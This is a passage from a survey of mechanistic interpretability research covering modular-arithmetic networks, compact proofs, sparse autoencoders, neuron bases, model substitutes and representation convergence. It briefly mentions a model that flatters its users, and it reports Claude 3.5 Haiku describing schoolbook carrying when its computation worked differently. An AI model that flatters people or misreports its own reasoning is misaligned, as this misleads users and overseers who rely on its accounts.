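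They therefore looked for predictions that only the coset account makes. In their 228 networks, the activations of more than 99% of units depended on cosets. If the computation relies on cancellation, reversing the signs of both contributions should leave accuracy intact, while reversing only one should sharply reduce it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when both signs were reversed and fell to 0% when only one was. Replacing ReLU with a formula that ignores signs even reduced the error, which the matrix account does not predict.

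In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed that each side had found part of the structure. The networks' weights involve a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For five cards, the usual set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges them in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights connecting an input to a unit have this structure exactly when they have both properties that the earlier studies had described.

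They also describe how the units work together, with one unit for every pair of vectors in the set. This explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The smallest suitable set for the more common representation has five vectors and needs 25 units, while the smallest for the rarer one has ten and needs 100.

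### Proofs as a test of understanding

Both earlier explanations had done well in ablations or interventions, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They used compact proofs, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced on small networks that find the largest of several numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without testing it on every input.

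The test uses a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A verifier could run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is slow and requires no understanding. It could also return 0% every time, which is fast but useless. A good explanation lets the verifier return a high bound in less time than running every input would take.

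The verifier of Wu and colleagues works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is too large for that difference to overturn.

In the example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the idealised lead is 3.5. If each real score differs from its idealised score by at most 1, the right answer can lose at most 1 and a rival can gain at most 1, so the real lead is at least 1.5 and the network must be right. With only one frequency, the idealised lead would be 0.38, and the same bound would not guarantee a correct answer.

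Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five cards. Running every input proved 100% accuracy in an average of 2.2 seconds per network. A proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average guaranteed accuracy of 50.4%, while the coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The proof from their explanation is faster because all 14,400 input pairs behave alike in the idealised network, so a single run covers them. The time saved would grow with six cards, since for a network with the same number of units, the work of running every input would increase 216-fold and the work of this proof only 36-fold.

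The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit their explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no unit. The descriptions in the two earlier studies were true of all 100 networks, so they did not reveal this difference. Interventions also revealed less than the guarantees did. Wu and colleagues repeated those of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results still appeared to support that account.

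This test depends much less on taste than most ways of judging an explanation, because anyone can check a guarantee and a running time. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends it because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together. It still requires some judgement, because someone has to turn an informal explanation into a verifier, and a clumsy translation can give a good explanation a poor guarantee. Wu and colleagues therefore do not treat the 0% for cosets as a refutation. Many small errors without any pattern can also add up and ruin a guarantee, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies as a main obstacle. A good proof also does not show that an explanation is unique, since one explanation could give a faster proof and another a tighter guarantee.

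### What carries over to other networks

These studies establish the existence claim for the networks they explain. The way researchers revised their explanations also supports realism. They revised them because they found facts about the weights that earlier work had missed, not because they wanted the explanations for a different purpose, and the later accounts usually kept much of the earlier ones. But the corrections show that an explanation can pass several tests and still be incomplete or partly wrong, even when the network is tiny and its task has an exact solution.

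Researchers also chose the tasks because the mathematics was already known. Waves are the natural tool for describing anything that repeats, so it made sense to look for them in a network that does modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a network needs to recognise sarcasm. The researchers could also run every possible input, which can't be done with a language model. The success of these studies is therefore weak evidence of how often networks in general have explanations this neat.

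Even on these tasks, many networks remain unexplained. About 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. McCracken and colleagues expect their account to extend to all groups, but they rely on results for modular addition and shuffles and did not test the many groups in between.

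One finding suggests that larger models can also contain compact mechanisms, though not necessarily the same ones as small networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model reuses the base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, rather than a circle of twelve months. It does the same for days of the week. Nobody would have predicted this method from the small networks, and other studies have found language models that do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

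## Large language models and the search for their natural parts

To explain a language model, researchers first have to decide what its parts are, without a theory of the task like the one that guided the work on modular addition. If the model is intelligible in its own terms, researchers who use different tools, or the same tool twice, should find the same parts. The main candidates are the network's own units and the dictionary items that sparse autoencoders find.

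### More features than units

The units are an obvious place to start because the network's design defines them. But many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120° from the others:

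A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0.

| Features present | Activations | Readings of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
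| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone can be recovered exactly, but two active features interfere with each other, and all three cancel out. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. It also makes single units hard to interpret. The first unit here is positive for A and negative for both B and C, so its activation alone does not show which feature is present.

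Larger layers have room for more features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), if a single set of weighted sums is to read every combination of features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features present at once. If the method instead searches for the sparsest combination of features that fits the activations, a width that grows in proportion to that number is enough.

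*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), citing toy models by Elhage and colleagues, notes that small networks definitely use superposition in some situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic units could have another cause, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so an autoencoder's success is weak evidence that a model uses it.

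The example also shows why the parts might be ambiguous. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could come from A and B together or from a fourth feature whose direction is opposite to C's, and it is impossible to tell which from the activations alone.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder chooses between such readings by means of its training objective. In a common version, training minimises

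‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the gap between the layer's activations, x, and their approximation, x̂. The second is a penalty on the amounts of the dictionary items, z, weighted by λ. Each item has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by using longer items in smaller amounts.

The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong parts, especially in a large dictionary. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe any coloured shape, with two items active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine items, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and a blue square contains an amount 1 of each, the penalty for the six-item dictionary is 2λ. A "blue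 square" item lies halfway between the two directions, so the nine-item dictionary needs √2 of it and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reproduce the network's representation exactly, so training favours the nine combinations even if the rest of the network handles colour and shape separately.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no objective that rewards only accurate reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

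### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and larger dictionaries often split a feature into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found this "feature splitting" in 2023. In a small dictionary, one feature responded to text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

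Splitting alone would not be much of a problem for a realist, because a finer set of parts can be consistent with a coarser one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for more serious disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no part breaks down into others. They tested eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 items each, and two for Gemma 2, a Google language model.

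To test for completeness, they added items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the error. The error fell when an item carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when the item duplicated information already there, which was then counted twice. They could predict the result fairly well from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two items with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Items with a similarity below 0.7 to every item in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary tended to reduce the error.

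By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the smallest dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. The error was still falling at the largest size, so even a dictionary with 98,304 items probably left something out.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the dictionary's items were atomic by training a second autoencoder on them. It rewrote each of the 49,152 items as a sum of about four components from a list of 2,304. For example, it split an item for Albert Einstein into components that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an item's components, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

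The sums explained only 55% of the variation in the items' directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so the ingredients cannot fully replace the item. But the ingredients closely resembled the items that a small autoencoder found when trained directly on GPT-2. A realist could take this resemblance as a sign that one hierarchy of features underlies the dictionaries and that each size shows a different level. The results rule out the simpler hope that a large enough dictionary would be the list of the model's parts. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

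### Dictionaries that differ only by chance

A simpler test is to train the same autoencoder twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two on one layer of Pythia-160m, each with 32,768 items. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights.

The order of items in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each item in one dictionary with an item in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. An autoencoder has two sets of weights for each item, one that detects it and one that adds it to the approximation. Paulo and Belrose counted an item as shared only if both sets of weights produced the same pairing, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each set.

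Only 42% of the items were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, the figure was 30%. Training more autoencoders helped surprisingly little. When nine were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the items in an average dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Shared items had better descriptions on average, but some items that appeared in only one dictionary also had good ones, so the unshared items were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the item matched with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Someone who trained only one autoencoder would see a list of interpretable items and could not tell what another seed would have found.

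Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the differences between dictionaries to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). A realist can fairly say that this shows a fault in the search. The overlap between dictionaries does depend on the method. Longer training increased it, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder found more than 90% of items shared. But larger dictionaries had less in common, which one would not expect if they were converging on a single list.

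Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how the overlap changes with the amount of training data. Their reference autoencoders were trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2, only 2% of the dictionary items matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the model's activations nearly as well as the reference, so a dictionary can reproduce activations accurately with far less data than it needs for its items to be reproducible.

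Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder trained on a fraction of the data will find the same features as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. One of the conditions is that every best solution contains the same features, so the theorem does not show that more data would lead to a single dictionary where several different ones are equally good.

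The realist's best reply comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Ghosh and colleagues summarise. Items that change with the seed contribute little to the approximation, and they cluster in groups of directions that reappear as groups. The groups would then be facts about the network, while the choice of individual directions within them would come from the method. This reply preserves much of the structure but gives up the individual features, which researchers name and put in their diagrams.

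### Whether everything is a feature

Smith's essay distinguishes the modest claim that some of a network's variables are directions in its activations from the strong claim that such features account for everything the network does. The search for a complete dictionary of features depends on the strong claim, but results like those on modular addition support the modest one.

Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. This goal is not written anywhere in the program, because the habit results from many rules about other things. A complete list of the program's variables could therefore leave it out. Similarly, a language model might tend to flatter its users without having a feature for flattery.

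This is a good reason not to equate an explanation with a list of features. It does not count against the existence claim, because the program's rules are still there and explain the habit. Someone would still have to work out the habit from the rules, which may be difficult.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers went back to the network's own neurons, by which they mean the units in the blocks that process each token separately, not the attention heads. Two researchers who open the same model will find the same neurons, which is not true of dictionaries.

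There is also a mechanical reason to prefer individual units. Suppose a layer of two units applies ReLU, which turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes turned by 45°, the same sums become (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, so turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of the correct (1, 0). The result of ReLU depends on the choice of axes because ReLU acts on each unit separately, whereas weighted sums can be computed equally well in any axes.

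Arora and colleagues think this explains one of their results. They looked for circuits that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are". Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of the same blocks, where weighted sums have already mixed the neurons together. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the mixed outputs.

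A small circuit of neurons is helpful only if people can say what the neurons do. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that most neurons have a single role. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, suggested that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

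Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and models. One neuron that responds to the Titanic also often detects that the next word will be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text, so the neuron had seemed to have unrelated functions as well. Other neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones, as when one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

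The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata says. It depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. For example, the Titanic neuron also responds weakly to steam engines and to other voyages, so people might count it as having one job or three.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into concepts and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts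 at once.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like an arbitrary mixture, but judged by its output, it has one function, which is to add "John". The number of functions a neuron has can therefore depend on whether a researcher examines its inputs or its output.

The 1% and the 90% therefore measure different things. Suppose a neuron contributes one concept in one text and a different concept in another. It would pass Shone and Dunlap's test as long as it never contributed both together, but Cammarata might count it as having two functions.

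Predictions are a stricter test than labels. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model. Another model then used the description to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

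Some evidence counts against treating neurons as the natural parts of a network. In a small pilot study of image models, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random autoencoder features, and an automated rater found the features much easier to interpret. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks neurons probably don't use superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. If that is right, neurons are natural parts of only some of the network, and researchers still need another way to divide up the residual stream.

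### What natural units would settle

If Cammarata is right that almost every neuron has one main function, a researcher's choice of autoencoder, dictionary size and seed would no longer affect the list of parts. Removing this source of rival explanations would strengthen the uniqueness claim.

However, it would not establish the claim, because agreement about the parts does not settle how they combine or how best to describe what they do. The OR-and-AND and counting descriptions of the exclusive-or network refer to the same units, and the rival circuits in GPT-2 all consist of the network's own parts.

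A list of neurons may also be too long to count as a compact explanation. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, though the measurement left out one group of neurons that is always active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000. The largest had to keep only 21.5%, but that was about 286,000 neurons because the model has 36 times as many.

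Nobody could read an explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons for every token. It could still be compressed if many of the neurons do similar work, just as a few sentences can describe the 512 units of a network for modular addition. Whether this is possible for a language model depends on how its neurons work together.

### Algorithms and collections of heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test case because we know a compact algorithm for it, but a model might have learned something else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several language models rely on many simple rules. For example, a neuron might be active when the answer lies in a certain range and raise the score of every number in that range. No single rule is enough to pick out the right answer, but more rules support it than any other number.

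*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied some of the same models and reported a version of the clock algorithm, with numbers arranged along a spiral. The two findings may partly describe the same thing, though they sound incompatible. For example, a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activation also repeats every ten numbers, like a wave. For a full account, researchers would have to determine which description better predicts the model's mistakes.

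Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes two processes that work side by side in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Neither result is enough alone, but if the estimate narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. When asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

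Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat such parallel mechanisms as typical of these models. They accept that a model can learn a compact principle that connects many facts. But training does not necessarily remove the cruder methods it learned earlier, so both may operate together. They consider this a deep difference from human understanding.

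Studies of factual knowledge show a similar mixture. Arora and colleagues studied how a language model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons. This is close to a textbook algorithm, with one step after another. But Shone and Dunlap report that a model recalls a fact through several paths at once, so making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so each path is readable, but the fact is not stored in any one place.

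As with the redundancy in GPT-2, a single account can cover all the parallel mechanisms, but it will be longer. These mechanisms also make it easier to mistake a partial explanation for a complete one, because a researcher who finds the last-digit process has found something real and may stop there.

Searching for a model's natural parts may not be worthwhile for every purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose whole models into interpretable components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted substantially towards work that can help AI safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons concern the urgency of safety problems, so the shift is not evidence that natural parts don't exist.

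### When a substitute does the job differently

Much of this research examines a substitute for the network. A transcoder, for example, is a second network that learns to reproduce a block's output from its input, with only a few units active at a time. Researchers then trace circuits through the transcoder, which may match the block's outputs without computing them in the same way.

A small example makes the problem clear. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and replaces any negative one with 0, handling each separately:

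outputs = ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)

In the training data, the inputs are always (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The layer needs two active units for (1, 1). A substitute can manage with one active unit for every input by using three units:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

outputs = a + c, b + c

| Input | Layer's outputs | Substitute's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
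| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (1.1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (1.2, 1.1) |

The substitute matches the layer perfectly on the training data and is sparser. A researcher who studied only the substitute would report a feature for "both inputs are on" that the layer doesn't have. The blue square example also involved an invented part, but here the invented part appears in an account of how the network computes.

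*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, demonstrates the same failure in a transcoder trained to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one input occurred often in the data, the transcoder learned a unit just for that input, memorising the answer that the layer calculates. The researchers largely prevented this by also training the transcoder to match the layer's response to small changes in the input. The last row of the table would expose the substitute in this way.

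That remedy is encouraging for realists, because the extra test compares the substitute with facts about the layer that do not depend on anyone's preferences. Substitutes for large models need more improvement. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting an autoencoder's approximation into a single layer usually made a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have improved since then, but an explanation that omits so much of a model's ability may omit the mechanism researchers are looking for. Working directly with neurons avoids this risk, which is part of its appeal.

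### Training a model to have readable parts

Developers can also try to train models with a simpler structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so it has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

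The researchers gave the models simple tasks and removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

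The model learned this compact algorithm from data, and the researchers did not choose its steps. The algorithm supports the existence claim for such models more directly than a dictionary does, because the parts in the explanation are the model's own units and connections. But the researchers built the model to make short explanations likely. An ordinary model might close quotations by the same method, or by several overlapping ones.

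A weight-sparse model needs far more computing power to train than an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Cammarata describes a less demanding case. The image network InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. Developers' decisions therefore partly determine how readable a network's parts are, even when they make those decisions for other reasons.

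Researchers could use a readable model to explain an ordinary one only if they showed that the two compute their answers in the same way.

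## Whether people can understand what a network has learned

Even if a network has only one correct explanation, people may be unable to understand it because of its concepts or its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a version of the intelligibility claim as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, since researchers can make little progress if most of a network's concepts make no sense to them.

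### Explanatory Optimism and alien concepts

Let M be the set of concepts a machine uses and H the set of concepts people understand. A concept in M − H, which the machine uses but people don't understand, may only be unfamiliar, as voltage is to a child, and a good teacher can explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine concept alien if it matters to the machine's computation but is fundamentally incomprehensible to people. Any alien concepts are therefore in M − H, but they may be only a small part of it, or there may be none.

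The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts do not prevent people from understanding what a network has learned. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanations, provided it falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids.

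Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they leave others to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it. They do not define an explanatory complexity class, so a defender of the principle can dismiss any incomprehensible machine as belonging to a higher class. They suggest measuring "most" by the share of variance explained, but something a chatbot does once in a million conversations barely affects that share, however harmful it is.

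They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. A person with pencil and paper is a general-purpose computer in this sense. But at one multiplication per second, a person would take about 32 years to compute one token by hand for a model with a billion weights, and the result would be a record of the arithmetic, which explains very little. So the fact that people can carry out any computation doesn't mean they can understand every one.

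Other research relates to the principle less directly. A network's concepts are intelligible if people already have them or can learn them, and researchers have looked for evidence of both.

### Whether models already share our concepts

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

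To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the images to one model and the captions to the other, then found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's activations:

alignment = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

For example, let k be 2. If a photograph of a beagle is closest to photographs of a wolf and a fox, while its caption is closest to the captions for the wolf and a cat, the beagle scores 1/2.

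Language models that predicted text better were also better aligned with vision models, but the highest alignment score was only 0.16. At that score, the two models shared on average about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated representations in a test of 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

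They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world and a family of networks that learn which observations occur together. The best such network makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

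log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If a normally occurs 1% of the time but occurs 4% of the time near b, this is log 4, or about 1.4. Images and text give the same number if every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. Real data don't meet this condition, because a caption leaves out most of a photograph, and some sentences are hard to photograph, such as a reviewer's counterexample, "I believe in the freedom of speech". In line with the theory, alignment rose when the captions were more detailed.

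### Testing the convergence

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models have wider layers, which produce more accidental similarity, and more layers, which give researchers more chances to find a good match. They corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that the beagle might be paired with a bridge, and recomputing the best score many times. If c is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

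(score − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if the original score is below c. A score of 0.4 looks impressive, but if c is 0.3, the calibrated score is only 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA, a common measure that compares the similarities among all the items at once, and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other but not about the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one.

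*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the emphasis on close neighbours. It argues that the important difference is between measures of which items are related and measures of exact distances. The researchers linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections and counted the connections that two models shared. This measure, which covers the whole arrangement, also rose with model size after calibration. The rise flattened as they required closer agreement about distances. At their moderate setting, a connection that is 5% longer in one model than in the other counts for less than 0.01 of a full match, so it is not surprising that models score poorly.

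However, the shortest set of connections always links each item to its nearest neighbour. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), such links make up about 88% of the connections that vision and language models share, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. Models also share more of the remaining connections than expected by chance, but there is no established trend with model size. The evidence for convergence is therefore still mainly about close neighbours.

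*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. This matters for intelligibility because two systems can place the same items close together without sharing concepts. Similarly, two librarians may shelve the same books side by side, one because of their subject and the other because of their publisher.

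Agreement between models also does not show that they agree with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if human brains share the same representation, then larger models, models with broader training, and models that handle both images and text should all match brain activity better. Huh and colleagues cite some evidence of a link with people. For example, language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does. But people wrote the text and often try to build AI that thinks like them, so the resemblance may come as much from human influence as from the structure of the world.

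### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, avoids part of this problem because it learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Probes alone do not show that a network uses a concept, but in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found directions in the activations for known strategic themes. Strengthening these directions could improve AlphaZero's play on puzzles about those themes, so it apparently uses some human concepts.

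Their main aim was to find concepts that people lack and teach them to grandmasters. The final results are in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Let z⁺ be the activations at some point in the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ the activations at the same point in a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that

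v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, so v stands for something the preferred continuation has more of. The inequality is reversed for things that AlphaZero is trying to avoid.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for those concepts just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

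The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
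|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

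Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. When the student was a network, Schut and colleagues also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games to check for general improvement, and this helped much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

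It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They never saw a label for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Someone can learn to find the right move without being able to say why it is right, much as native speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. This ability is a kind of understanding, but it would not be enough for an engineer who needs to predict when a network will fail.

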